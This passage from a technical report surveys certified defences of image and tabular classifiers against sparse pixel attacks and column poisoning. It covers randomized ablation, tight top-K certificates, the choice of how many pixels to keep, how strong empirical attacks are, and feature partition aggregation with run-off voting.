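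Voráček tested the betting method with Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10. On average, it needed 531 votes to decide whether an image was certifiable at l2 radius 0.5, and about 2,100 to 2,200 at radii 1.25 and 2. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries a few fixed sample sizes in turn, needed 1,976 to 4,623. Estimating a share precisely still takes many more votes, about 200,000 to narrow the interval to a width of 0.01. Ablation rarely needs such precision, because its radius is a whole number and sampling can stop once the interval lies between the shares required for two consecutive radii. Voráček's experiments did not include ablation, but the betting method applies to any yes-or-no vote.

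Early stopping also needs a minimum number of samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) analyses a rule that stops sampling an AI system once its most common answer is certain. At 95% confidence, the rule needs at least 53 samples even if they all agree, so it doesn't help when the limit is 20. This minimum hardly matters for ablation, which usually uses thousands of samples.

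Other methods use smaller samples for easy inputs or reuse results from a related classifier. *RRISE* (2026) notes that these methods reduce the average computation but still require running the base model on noisy inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reduces computation further by weakening the guarantee. Its method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a fast test calibrated on unlabelled examples. On ImageNet with Gaussian noise, the test took one forward pass, or 51 including the choice of label, against 2,000 for ordinary smoothing. It approved 56% of images at l2 radius 0.14, compared with 70% for smoothing.

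ProxC's error rate is an average over future inputs. At most 5% of them may pass the test even though an attack has changed their label. This might suit a service that handles many routine images, but it would be a poor basis for trusting one important decision, because the errors could be concentrated in one class or group of inputs.

### The least favourable base classifier

Sampling error can make a certified radius too small, and so could the formula itself. Levine and Feizi proved that their condition is sufficient, but not that it is the best possible. Jia and colleagues settled this question by working out the worst base classifier consistent with the observed vote shares.

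They first sort the ablated copies by which input can produce them. Both the original and the altered input can produce a copy that hides every changed position, but only one of them can produce a given copy that shows a changed position, because their values differ there. For each input, the copies that the other cannot produce therefore make up a share Δ of the total.

Suppose that a base classifier gives the winning label to a share p₁ of the original's copies, and we know nothing else about the classifier. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistical testing, gives the arrangement of votes that leaves this label with the smallest share after the attack. It places the label first on the copies that are most likely under the original relative to the altered input, which are the copies that only the original can produce. These disappear after the attack, so the label keeps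 only the p₁ − Δ that lies on common copies. The runner-up's share is largest when all of its p₂ votes lie on common copies and it also wins every copy that only the altered input can produce, which gives it p₂ + Δ.

The five-pixel image with two visible pixels is small enough to show this in full. The attacker changes one pixel, and the winner leads by eight votes to two on the original image:

| Copies | Number | Votes for the winner | Votes for the runner-up |
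|---|---|---|---|
| From the original only | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| From either image | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| From the altered image only | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The original image receives the votes in the top two rows, and the altered image receives those in the bottom two, so an eight-to-two lead becomes a four-to-six deficit. The margin condition correctly leaves this image uncertified, because the lead of 0.6 is less than 2Δ = 0.8.

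### What tightness means

Jia and colleagues prove that if the top-1 radius is r, then for any attack on more than r positions there is a base classifier that fits the known bounds on the vote shares and either loses the original label or produces a tie. Nobody can therefore certify a larger radius from those bounds alone. The theorem has some technical conditions, chiefly that the bounds allow shares that add up to 1.

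The result applies to the margin condition, since the majority condition can give a smaller radius.

Even when the certified radius is tight, a real classifier may still be correct one pixel beyond it. The worst-case classifier in the table correctly classifies every copy that shows the attacked pixel's original value, misclassifies every copy that shows the new value, and makes all its other mistakes on copies that hide the pixel. A trained network's votes are unlikely to favour the attacker this much.

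Levine and Feizi's experiments suggest that the gap is large. They attacked 275 MNIST digits with the Pointwise attack, which searches for small sets of pixels without using gradients. For half of the digits, the attack needed to change at least 31 pixels, compared with a median certificate of 8. With 31 changed pixels, about 85% of the ablated copies include at least one of them. The base classifier must therefore have labelled many of these copies correctly, although the proof assumes that it mislabels them all. A stronger attack might succeed with fewer pixels, so 31 is an upper limit on the true median.

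A better certificate for the same ablation scheme would have to use more than the vote shares. It could, for example, use a property of the base classifier that rules out the worst arrangement, and Jia and colleagues name this as a direction for future work. Such a certificate would be less general than the present one, which is valid for any base classifier.

### Keeping a label among the top K

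Some systems, such as search engines and some image services, return several likely labels instead of one. For a smoothed classifier, the top-K prediction is the set of K labels with the largest vote shares. Jia and colleagues certify that a chosen label stays in this set. They write k for the number of labels, but this report uses k for the number of visible positions.

To push a label out of the top K, an attacker has to raise K rivals to at least its level. Levine and Feizi's theorem limits each rival's gain to Δ separately, as if every rival could win all the affected votes. In fact they have to share them. Let p be the chosen label's share, and let Sₜ be the combined share of the t weakest among its K strongest rivals. After the attack, those t rivals hold at most Sₜ + Δ between them, so at least one of them has no more than the average. The label is safe if

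p − Δ > (Sₜ + Δ)/t for at least one t from 1 to K.

With K = 1, this is the ordinary margin condition.

Suppose an ImageNet label has a share of 0.30, and its three strongest rivals have 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. The label is in second place, so it has no top-1 certificate. To remove it from the top three, an attacker must lift both of the weaker rivals above it. If each could gain the full Δ, the proof would cover 6 changed pixels when 1,000 pixels are visible. Because the two have to share the gain, setting t = 2 gives

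0.30 − Δ > (0.15 + Δ)/2,

which holds whenever Δ is below 0.15. That covers 8 pixels.

The top-K radius r is tight to within one pixel. In the worst case the attacker divides the votes equally among several rivals, but votes come in whole copies and may not divide evenly. Jia and colleagues therefore allow the attacker one more pixel, which provides at least one extra copy to make up the difference. They prove that no method using only the same bounds can certify more than r + 1 pixels. Gaussian noise avoids this problem because its probabilities vary continuously, and Jia, Cao and colleagues had already proved an exactly tight top-K radius for it in l2 distance.

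On ImageNet, the new certificate guarantees that the correct label stays in the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker can change 5 pixels. The corresponding top-1 figure is 60.8%. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 78.0% and 63.6%. The top-3 guarantee is weaker because it allows the correct label to drop from first place to third, and on CIFAR-10 three labels chosen at random would include the correct one 30% of the time.

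Converting the earlier l2 certificate gives only 9.0% on ImageNet and 0.4% on CIFAR-10. Rewriting one colour pixel can move an image an l2 distance of √3, so covering 5 pixels requires a radius of √15, or about 3.87. A ball of that size also contains images with small changes to every pixel, and the certificate has to cover them too. The comparison may slightly understate Gaussian noise, because Jia and colleagues tried standard deviations only up to 1. At that level, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a top-1 radius of about 3.81, just short of the 3.87 needed for 5 pixels. This explains why Gaussian smoothing's top-1 score on ImageNet falls from 8.8% at 4 pixels to zero at 5.

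### Where the top-1 gain comes from

The new method also improves on Levine and Feizi's for ordinary top-1 predictions. Three changes could be responsible: rounding the vote shares, bounding the runner-up separately, or drawing more samples. Jia and colleagues' tests on 500 images from each dataset make it possible to separate them. These are the certified accuracies for the two ways of bounding the runner-up:

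| Dataset and bound on the runner-up | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one minus the winner's bound | 70.4% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 64.6% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, separate bound | 74.6% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, one minus the winner's bound | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet, separate bound | 63.4% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 60.8% |

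Rounding contributes nothing to these differences. Every true vote share is a multiple of 1/C(d, k), so Jia and colleagues round the winner's lower bound up to the next multiple and each rival's upper bound down. In theory, this makes their radius at least as large as Levine and Feizi's. With 1,000 of 50,176 pixels visible, however, the multiples are less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ apart. Jia and colleagues found the effect negligible and applied the rounding in every row. It could matter only for inputs with so few possible copies that a computer could label them all instead of sampling.

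The entire gain in the table, 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points, comes from bounding the runner-up separately. If the winning class for an ImageNet image has half the votes and the runner-up has a fifth, the majority condition cannot certify the image at any radius, because the winner's share is not above one half. With 100,000 votes, separate bounds guarantee a lead of at least 0.286, which is enough to certify a radius of 7 pixels.

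Computing separate bounds loses some precision, because SimuEM, the method in the table, divides α by the number of labels, which gives each ImageNet bound a failure probability of one in a million. In these results, the better bound on the runner-up more than makes up for the lost precision, at least with 100,000 votes and up to 5 changed pixels. Jia, Cao and colleagues found in earlier tests with Gaussian noise that SimuEM did better at small radii and the simpler method did better at large ones. When an image has a large radius, the winning label has nearly all the votes, so subtracting its share from 1 already gives a good bound on the runner-up.

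A top-1 certificate also doesn't require dividing α among all the labels. Voráček observes that only the winner and the rival with the most observed votes need bounds. That rival may not be the true runner-up, but its higher count gives it an upper bound at least as large as the true runner-up's. Each bound can then use half of α instead of a thousandth. In his tests with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, a separate bound on the runner-up raised the average l2 radius from 0.50 to 0.61. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims for a similar gain by partitioning the labels before computing the intervals.

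Larger samples explain none of the gain in the table, because every row uses 100,000 votes and α = 0.001. They would also explain little of any difference from results obtained with Levine and Feizi's original settings. To certify 5 pixels on ImageNet, the original 10,000 votes at α = 0.05 require an observed vote share of about 0.604, compared with 0.601 for 100,000 votes at α = 0.001. Only images with a share between those two values would gain a certificate.

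## How many pixels to keep

Raising k, the number of visible pixels, makes the ablated copies easier to label but raises the vote share needed for a given certified radius. In 2019, Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by training a separate base classifier for each k.

### Handwritten digits

For MNIST they used a small network with two convolutional layers and tried 20 values of k, from 5 to 100, nine of which are in the table. The table's last two columns can be calculated from the overlap probability alone. The largest possible radius is the most that could be certified if the base classifier labelled every copy correctly.

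| Visible pixels k | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius | Vote share needed for 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.32% | none | 101 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 74.90% | 0 | 52 | 0.598 |
| 20 | 90.29% | 3 | 26 | 0.688 |
| 30 | 94.68% | 7 | 17 | 0.769 |
| 40 | 96.27% | 8 | 13 | 0.844 |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 | 0.878 |
| 60 | 97.78% | 7 | 8 | 0.973 |
| 75 | 98.28% | 6 | 6 | impossible |
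| 100 | 98.75% | 4 | 5 | impossible |

With 20 visible pixels, the proof could cover up to 26 changed pixels, but the median certified radius is only 3 because the base classifier mislabels too many copies. With 75 visible pixels, the median equals the largest possible radius, so even a perfect base classifier could not raise it. The highest median is 8, with either 40 or 45 visible pixels. Levine and Feizi preferred 45 because its clean accuracy is slightly higher. An ordinary convolutional network labels about 99.1% of the digits correctly, so the defence lowers accuracy by roughly 2.4 percentage points.

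They compared the values of k on the test set, which can overstate the result for the best k. The effect should be small with 10,000 test images, and a later rerun supports this. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained new models with the published code, raised the confidence level to 99.99%, and again found a highest median of 8, for k between 35 and 45.

### Colour photographs

The defence lowers accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi used ResNet18, a standard image network that labels 93.02% of the test images correctly when given the whole images.

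| Visible pixels k | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.41% | 6 | 27 |
| 50 | 74.21% | 7 | 13 |
| 75 | 78.25% | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 80.91% | 6 | 6 |
| 125 | 83.25% | 5 | 5 |
| 150 | 85.22% | 4 | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, keeping k = 75 pixels certifies a median of 7 pixels but lowers accuracy by about 15 points. Levine and Feizi attribute the difference from MNIST to CIFAR-10's images being complex but small, so each pixel carries a lot of information about the label. The same property seems to help attackers. Carlini and Wagner's sparse attack changes 5.9 pixels on average to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network, compared with 8.5 on MNIST.

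From k = 100 upwards, the median radius is as large as the proof allows, so at least half of the images reach the maximum and only a smaller k could increase their radii. At k = 75, the base classifier labels 74.08% of the ablated test copies correctly, which is also the correct label's average vote share. A radius of 7 requires a share above 0.914, and at least half of the images exceed that, so the correct label's share in the other half can average no more than about 0.57. CIFAR-10 images therefore tend to be either very secure or close to losing their label.

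The same split is clearer on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi tested 400 images with ResNet50, a larger network with 76.15% accuracy on whole images.

| Visible pixels k | Clean accuracy | Median radius, all images | Median radius, correctly labelled images | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.75% | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.00% | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.50% | 11 | 16 | 17 |

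At all three settings, the median radius among correctly labelled images is between 91% and 97% of the maximum, so k limits the radius for most of them. The system mislabels or abstains on the other 37% to 47% of images, where the limit is the network's ability to recognise an object from 1% to 4% of its pixels.

The median over all images can mislead because it combines these two limits. At k = 500, the system labels 211 of the 400 images correctly, 11 more than half. The overall median is therefore about the twelfth-lowest of those 211 radii, which is 0, even though half of the 211 have radii of 63 or more. A network a few percentage points more accurate at k = 500 might have a much higher overall median. The choice of k = 1,000 as the best setting thus depends partly on how accurately one network classified very sparse copies.

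### Memorising images from fragments

Levine and Feizi expected random ablation to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns its training images by heart instead of learning features that carry over to new ones. The network almost never sees the same ablated copy twice. With 25 visible pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has about 10⁵⁰ possible copies. ResNet18 nevertheless labelled far more copies of the training images correctly than copies of the test images:

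| Visible pixels k | ResNet18, training | ResNet18, test | ResNet50, training | ResNet50, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 83.16% | 57.72% | 83.89% | 57.58% |
| 50 | 96.63% | 68.29% | 96.91% | 69.45% |
| 75 | 99.33% | 74.08% | 99.09% | 75.22% |
| 100 | 99.76% | 77.88% | 99.66% | 79.54% |
| 150 | 99.95% | 83.16% | 99.92% | 84.43% |

The length of training may explain part of this. The network went through the training set 400 times, with a new random choice of pixels for each small batch of images. At k = 25, each pixel of a training image was therefore visible about ten times on average, so the network received nearly every pixel over the full training run, though never a whole image at once.

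Levine and Feizi then tried ResNet50. For k of 50 or more, it overfitted slightly less than ResNet18 despite its greater capacity, and its test accuracy was 1.1 to 1.7 points higher. At k = 25 it was no better than ResNet18. That is disappointing, because small values of k leave the most room for improvement. At k = 25, the median radius is 6 out of a possible 27. They computed no certificates for the larger network, because running it 10,000 times per image would have taken too much computation for such a small gain.

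### The best k depends on the aim

A moderate k gives the best median, but defending against larger attacks requires a smaller k. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applies the randomized method to attacks on any 25 pixels. On MNIST, the smallest setting, k = 5, did best, certifying 7.58% of the digits, although it labelled only 32.44% correctly. k = 20 certified 0.10%, and k = 25 certified none because its largest possible radius is 21. On CIFAR-10, k = 25 certified 13.28% of the images, and larger values certified none.

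Even k = 25 was probably too large for CIFAR-10. Certifying 25 changed pixels at that setting requires a vote share of about 0.965. Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned k on validation data, trying values as low as 5, and certified 28.21% of the images against the same attack with the same type of certificate.

A user who needs to defend against only a few changed pixels can keep more of the image. On CIFAR-10, raising k from 75 to 150 lowers the median radius by three pixels and raises clean accuracy by seven points. Jia and colleagues found the same pattern for top-3 predictions. With more visible pixels, certified accuracy starts higher but falls to zero sooner as the number of changed pixels grows.

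The certificate itself also affects the best k. Hammoudeh and Lowd repeated Levine and Feizi's experiments with the margin condition and a separate bound on the runner-up:

| Dataset | Condition | Best k | Median certified radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Majority | 35 to 45 | 8 | 95.7% to 96.9% |
| MNIST | Margin over runner-up | 25 | 10 | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Majority | 30 to 75 | 7 | 69.6% to 78.5% |
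| CIFAR-10 | Margin over runner-up | 10 to 15 | 10 | 61.7% to 64.7% |

A copy with only 15 visible pixels is often ambiguous, so the votes are split among several labels. To certify 10 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 at k = 15, the majority condition requires the top label to have more than 0.638 of the votes. The margin condition requires only a lead of more than 0.276 over every other label, so a label with 45% of the votes passes if no rival has more than 15%. This makes small values of k more usable. At k = 10, the margin condition raises the median number of certified pixels on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 10. Defences with fixed groups of pixels have since reached medians of 13 on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST.

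There can be much less room to choose k with tabular data. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested ablation on a weather dataset with 128 columns, counting a temperature prediction as correct if it was within 3°C. With 45 columns visible (k = 45), a linear model reached a median radius of 1, the largest possible at that k, and an accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 86.05% for a linear model that used every column. Reducing k to 12 raised the maximum radius to 6, but the median stayed at 1 and accuracy fell to 57.7%. A few pixels can stand in for the rest of an image because neighbouring pixels often carry similar information, but the columns of a table are probably less interchangeable.

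### Eight pixels certified, 31 attacked

With k = 45, the certified median on MNIST is 8 pixels, while the attack in Levine and Feizi's test changed a median of 31 pixels to fool the classifier. This was the Pointwise attack of Schott and colleagues, which starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and restores original pixels as long as the label stays wrong. The attack needs no gradients, so it suits a classifier that decides by counting votes. Using a public implementation also let Levine and Feizi compare their results with those Schott and colleagues had published for other models.

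They ran the attack ten times on each digit and kept the smallest change it found. They attacked only 275 digits because every query to the smoothed classifier used 10,000 ablated copies. For other models, the median was 9 pixels for an undefended convolutional network, 4 for one trained to resist l∞ attacks, and 22 for the best defence that Schott and colleagues had tested.

The true median for the ablation classifier could lie anywhere from 8 to 31 pixels, so the guarantee is loose, the attack is weak, or both. Levine and Feizi take the closeness of their certified median of 8 to the 9 pixels needed against the undefended network as a sign that the certificate is tight, but that comparison involves two different classifiers.

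The guarantee is probably loose, because the proof assumes that the attacker controls the network's label for every copy that shows a changed pixel. After an attack on 8 pixels, about four in five of these copies show exactly one changed pixel alongside 44 unchanged ones. The guarantee would be exact only if that one pixel changed the label in nearly every case, which is unlikely for a real network.

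A better formula would not close the gap. Hammoudeh and Lowd's rerun at k = 45 used the margin condition, which is already tight for an unknown base classifier, and still gave a median of 8.

The attack is probably weak as well. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, compared it with two attacks of their own. CornerSearch tries turning each pixel fully black or white, ranks these changes by their effect, and combines the most promising ones at random. PGD₀ follows the network's gradient and, after each step, keeps only the allowed number of changed pixels. On an undefended MNIST network, the median fell only from 8 pixels with the Pointwise attack to 7 with CornerSearch. The differences were larger on networks trained to resist attacks. These are the shares of 500 digits that each network still labelled correctly when the attacker could change 15 pixels:

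| Training of the network | Pointwise | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Against l2 attacks | 73.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| Against l0 attacks | 55.8% | 74.6% | 39.8% |

The l2-trained network withstands 15 changed pixels on nearly three quarters of the digits when tested with the Pointwise attack, but on about a third when tested with PGD₀. PGD₀ does badly against the l0-trained network, which learned from examples generated with PGD₀.

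CornerSearch is still fairly close in strength to newer attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compares it with sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two gradient attacks with a random search, on five networks trained to resist sparse attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels. With 10 changed pixels, CornerSearch failed on between 0.2 and 2.7 percentage points more of the images than sparse-AutoAttack did. CornerSearch's advantage over the Pointwise attack is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how much current attacks would improve on Pointwise.

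Some newer attacks have improved on older ones by much more. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation that a gradient method can reduce, and erases changes too small to matter. On each of two MNIST networks trained to resist l2 and l∞ attacks, the best earlier attack changed a median of 18 pixels. *σ-zero* reduced the median to 16 on one network and 9 on the other.

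No single attack is reliable everywhere, however. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares attacks that can change 20 pixels on one CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse attacks. σ-zero failed on 85.8% of images, a random search on 61.4%, and the paper's own attack, GRS, on 58.0%. GRS uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap and what values to give them, but keeps a swap only if it brings the network closer to an error. A version that accepted every suggestion failed on 87.2%. Combining GRS with sparse-AutoAttack lowered the failure rate only from 58.0% to 56.3%, so the strongest methods now give similar results, but a poorly matched attack can overestimate robustness by almost 30 points.

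These results make it likely that 31 pixels overstates the ablation classifier's robustness, but they give no reason to think the true figure is close to 8. If a modern attack improved on the Pointwise attack by as little as CornerSearch did on the undefended network, the median would fall to about 27. If it halved the figure, as σ-zero did in its better case, the median would be about 15. This range is only a guess, because it relies on results from other kinds of network. But even its lower end is nearly twice the certified radius, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and a loose guarantee is the more certain cause.

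Neither Cinà and colleagues nor *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attacked an ablation classifier, so a direct test is still missing. With 10,000 steps and 10,000 copies per step, GRS would need 100 million forward passes and as many backward passes for each digit. An attacker could avoid many of these by using the same 10,000 sets of visible pixels throughout, because changing one pixel could then change the votes of only the copies that show it, about 574 out of 10,000 at k = 45.

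## Removing the randomness with disjoint groups of features

Sampling error disappears if the defence fixes a few dozen or a few hundred partial views in advance and classifies all of them. If no two views share a position, each position the attacker changes can affect at most one vote, so counting the votes gives a certificate that holds with certainty.

### One vote for each group

The derandomized defence divides the d positions into T groups, with each position in exactly one group. T now stands for the number of groups, not a set of visible positions. The groups are the same for every input. For each group, one model labels the input using only the positions in that group. The label with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the label with the lower number.

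Suppose the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. Changing one position alters the input of one model. In the worst case, that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Changing r positions therefore cuts the lead by at most 2r. The winner is safe if some lead remains, or if the lead falls to zero and the tie goes its way. This gives the certified radius:

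r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up has the lower number and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. If several labels share second place, the one with the lowest number counts as the runner-up, because it wins the most ties.

Here are three invented results for a handwritten digit whose 784 pixels are split into 25 groups of 31 or 32. The remaining votes go to other labels.

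| Winner | Runner-up | Certified radius | Worst case at that radius | Worst case with one more change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3", 15 votes | "8", 6 votes | 4 | 11 to 10 | 10 to 11 |
| "3", 14 votes | "8", 6 votes | 4 | 10 to 10, and 3 wins the tie | 9 to 11 |
| "8", 14 votes | "3", 6 votes | 3 | 11 to 9 | 10 to 10, and 3 wins the tie |

Each certificate takes 25 forward passes and has no failure probability. The radius is also the largest provable from the votes alone, since an attacker who controls the vote of every model whose input includes a changed feature can always flip the prediction by changing one more feature than the radius allows.

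Disjoint groups also make top-K certificates exact, whereas the sampled version is tight only to within one pixel. Hammoudeh and Lowd compute the radius by moving votes one at a time from the chosen label to whichever label is just outside the top K, stopping when the chosen label is about to drop out. They prove that no attacker can do better.

### From training data to pixels

The idea comes from work on poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split a training set into disjoint groups, trained one model on each group and combined their predictions by vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains that a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each labelled example into a group number, decides where the example goes. Inserting an example therefore does not move the others to different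 groups. Adding or removing one example affects only one model, and the same half-gap formula applies. The method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images on MNIST, and against nine on CIFAR-10.

Levine and Feizi also gave a version for attackers who change only the training labels. Each model learns from all the training images but uses only the labels in its own group. Hiding pixels instead of labels turns this into a defence against sparse attacks on the input.

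Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, made that step while studying a different family of attacks. They measured an attack by summing |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|^p over all positions, with p between 0 and 1. As p approaches 0, every change counts as 1 whatever its size, so the sum becomes the l0 distance. Their defence gives the classifier only a range that contains each pixel's value. In the l0 case, that range either gives the exact value or runs from 0 to 1, which reveals nothing. Each pixel is visible in exactly one of T copies of the image, and a single network labels all of them.

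The certificates were somewhat smaller than those of randomized ablation, especially on ImageNet, but took much less computation. The slowest setting took 100 forward passes and 0.13 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Randomized ablation took 11,000 passes and 16 seconds on four. Counting the time on all four cards, the difference is about four times larger than the number of passes explains, so part of it comes from the implementation.

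Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature partition aggregation (FPA) trains a separate model on each group of features. They describe it as the transpose of deep partition aggregation. If the training data is a table with one row per example and one column per feature, deep partition aggregation divides the rows among the models, and FPA divides the columns.

### A run-off between the two leading labels

The half-gap formula ignores models that vote for neither of the two leading labels, even though many of them may prefer the winner to the runner-up. FPA can use these preferences through a run-off election, a rule that Rezaei and colleagues designed for deep partition aggregation. It needs no retraining:

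1. Each model votes for its highest-scoring label, and the two labels with the most votes go to the final.
2. Each model then backs whichever finalist it scores higher, and the finalist with more support wins.

Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate this with four models and three labels:

| Model | Score for label 0 | Score for label 1 | Score for label 2 | First-round vote | Choice in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
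| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Label 0 has two first-round votes, and the other labels have one each. An ordinary vote has a certified radius of 0, because moving one vote from label 0 to label 1 makes label 1 the winner. In the run-off, model 1 prefers label 0 to label 1, so label 0 wins three to one.

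An attacker can defeat the run-off winner w in two ways. One is to make another label y beat it in the final. If y is not yet a finalist, the attacker must also lift it past the other finalist, z. The same corrupted models can serve both purposes, so the harder task sets the number required. Write V(a, b) for label a's first-round lead over b, and S(a, b) for the number of models that score a above b minus the number that do the reverse. In both cases, subtract 1 if b has the lower number. The winner is safe from this attack up to

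min over y of max(⌊V(z, y)/2⌋, ⌊S(w, y)/2⌋).

The other way is to keep w out of the final, which requires two rivals to overtake it in the first round. Moving a vote from w to one rival cuts w's lead over that rival by two and its lead over the other by one. If the leads are a and b, the number of changes that w can withstand is

D(a, b) = 1 + min(D(a − 2, b − 1), D(a − 1, b − 2)),

with D(a, b) = 0 when neither lead exceeds 1, except when both equal 1. A computer can tabulate D once and look up every pair of rivals. The certified radius is the smaller of the results for the two kinds of attack.

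In the four-model example, both results are 1. If the attacker makes model 3 vote for label 1 in both rounds, the first-round votes for labels 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2 and 1. Label 0 still reaches the final by winning its tie with label 2. The final between labels 0 and 1 is then tied at two votes each, and label 0 wins that tie too.

The run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 12.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. When there are only two labels, the run-off is the same as an ordinary vote.

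### Attacks on the training data

Each FPA model learns only from the columns in its own group. If an attacker rewrites one column in every training example, only one model can change. Rewriting the same column in the test input affects the same model, so the column counts only once. A certificate for r columns therefore covers three kinds of attack: evasion, which alters only the test input; poisoning, which alters only the training data; and backdoors, which plant a pattern in the training data and use it to trigger an error at test time. Training must be deterministic, with any random seed fixed, so that a model whose columns are untouched comes out exactly the same.

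The single network in Levine and Feizi's 2022 defence does not offer this protection, because it learns from every group of pixels. A corrupted pixel position in the training images could therefore alter the network's weights and affect every vote.

Deep partition aggregation protects against a different attacker, one who can rewrite a few whole training examples, and assumes that nobody has tampered with the test input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method covers backdoors only if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. FPA has no useful guarantee against a new training example, because that example adds a value to every column.

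On CIFAR-10, FPA certified 41.0% of the test images against changes to 25 pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd equate this to 1.25 million changed pixels across the 50,000 training images. That figure is correct only if the attacker uses the same 25 positions in every image. Changing one pixel in each of 26 images, at 26 different positions, exceeds the bound. The guarantee therefore suits a network of sensors, where an intruder controls particular columns of the data, better than a collection of photographs from many sources.

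It also assumes that the training labels are correct. Every model learns from all the labels, so one wrong label could in principle change every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that dividing the training examples among the models, as well as the features, would solve this. But with 115 models, each would learn from only about 435 CIFAR-10 images and nine pixels of each. They also propose giving every model all the examples but only a share of the labels, so that each model treats most of its data as unlabelled. They leave comparing the two approaches to future experiments.

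### Results against randomized ablation

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with randomized ablation on two image datasets and two tabular datasets. For randomized ablation, they used the certificate of Jia and colleagues with 100,000 copies per input. The tabular datasets are Weather, the temperature dataset with 128 columns, and Ames, which has 352 columns describing houses. For Ames, a predicted price counts as correct if it is within 15% of the actual price.

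To predict a number, the ensemble returns the median of the models' predictions. With 21 models, the median stays below the upper limit as long as at least 11 predictions do. If 15 predictions are below the limit, the attacker can corrupt any four models without pushing the median above it. The same calculation for the lower limit gives a second number, and the radius is the smaller of the two.

| Dataset | FPA, ordinary vote | FPA, run-off | Randomized ablation |
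|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| MNIST | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Weather | 4 | same as ordinary vote | 1 |
| Ames | 3 | same as ordinary vote | 1 |

These are each method's best median certified radii. They come at some cost in clean accuracy on MNIST, where FPA labels 87.2% of the digits correctly at its best median, compared with 93.1% for randomized ablation. If FPA uses fewer groups and only has to match the median of randomized ablation, it is more accurate on all four datasets:

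| Dataset | Median radius to match | Accuracy, FPA | Accuracy, randomized ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 75.0% | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 10 | 96.1% | 93.1% |
| Weather | 1 | 85.3% | 75.2% |
| Ames | 1 | 84.6% | 67.2% |

FPA was also 235 times faster at certifying an input on MNIST, 743 times on CIFAR-10, 1,082 times on Ames and 3,134 times on Weather. A CIFAR-10 image took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 5.4 seconds. Much of this speed-up depends on the choice of 100,000 copies. With the 11,000 that Levine and Feizi originally used, it would be about a ninth as large, roughly 26 to 345 times.

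On images, FPA takes longer to train than randomized ablation because it needs a network for every group. On one graphics card, training 115 CIFAR-10 networks took about 17 hours and training 25 took just under four, while randomized ablation took less than two. The networks are independent, so someone with enough hardware could train them all at once in about nine minutes. On tabular data, FPA was faster, training 31 Weather models in under five minutes, while one ablation model took nearly an hour and a half. For this data, FPA can use gradient-boosted decision trees, which suit tables well but do not work with the random hiding of columns during training.

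Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test FPA on ImageNet, and they note that existing certified poisoning defences avoid the full dataset because of the computation needed for training. Levine and Feizi's shared network avoids this computation but does not protect against poisoning.

### Why the method with the lower ceiling has the higher median

In theory, FPA should certify less than randomized ablation. Suppose both methods show each voter the same number of positions, k = d/T, and every voter is right. With disjoint groups, the lead is T, so the largest radius is about 0.5T. With randomized ablation, the largest radius is about 0.69 · d/k, which equals 0.69T.

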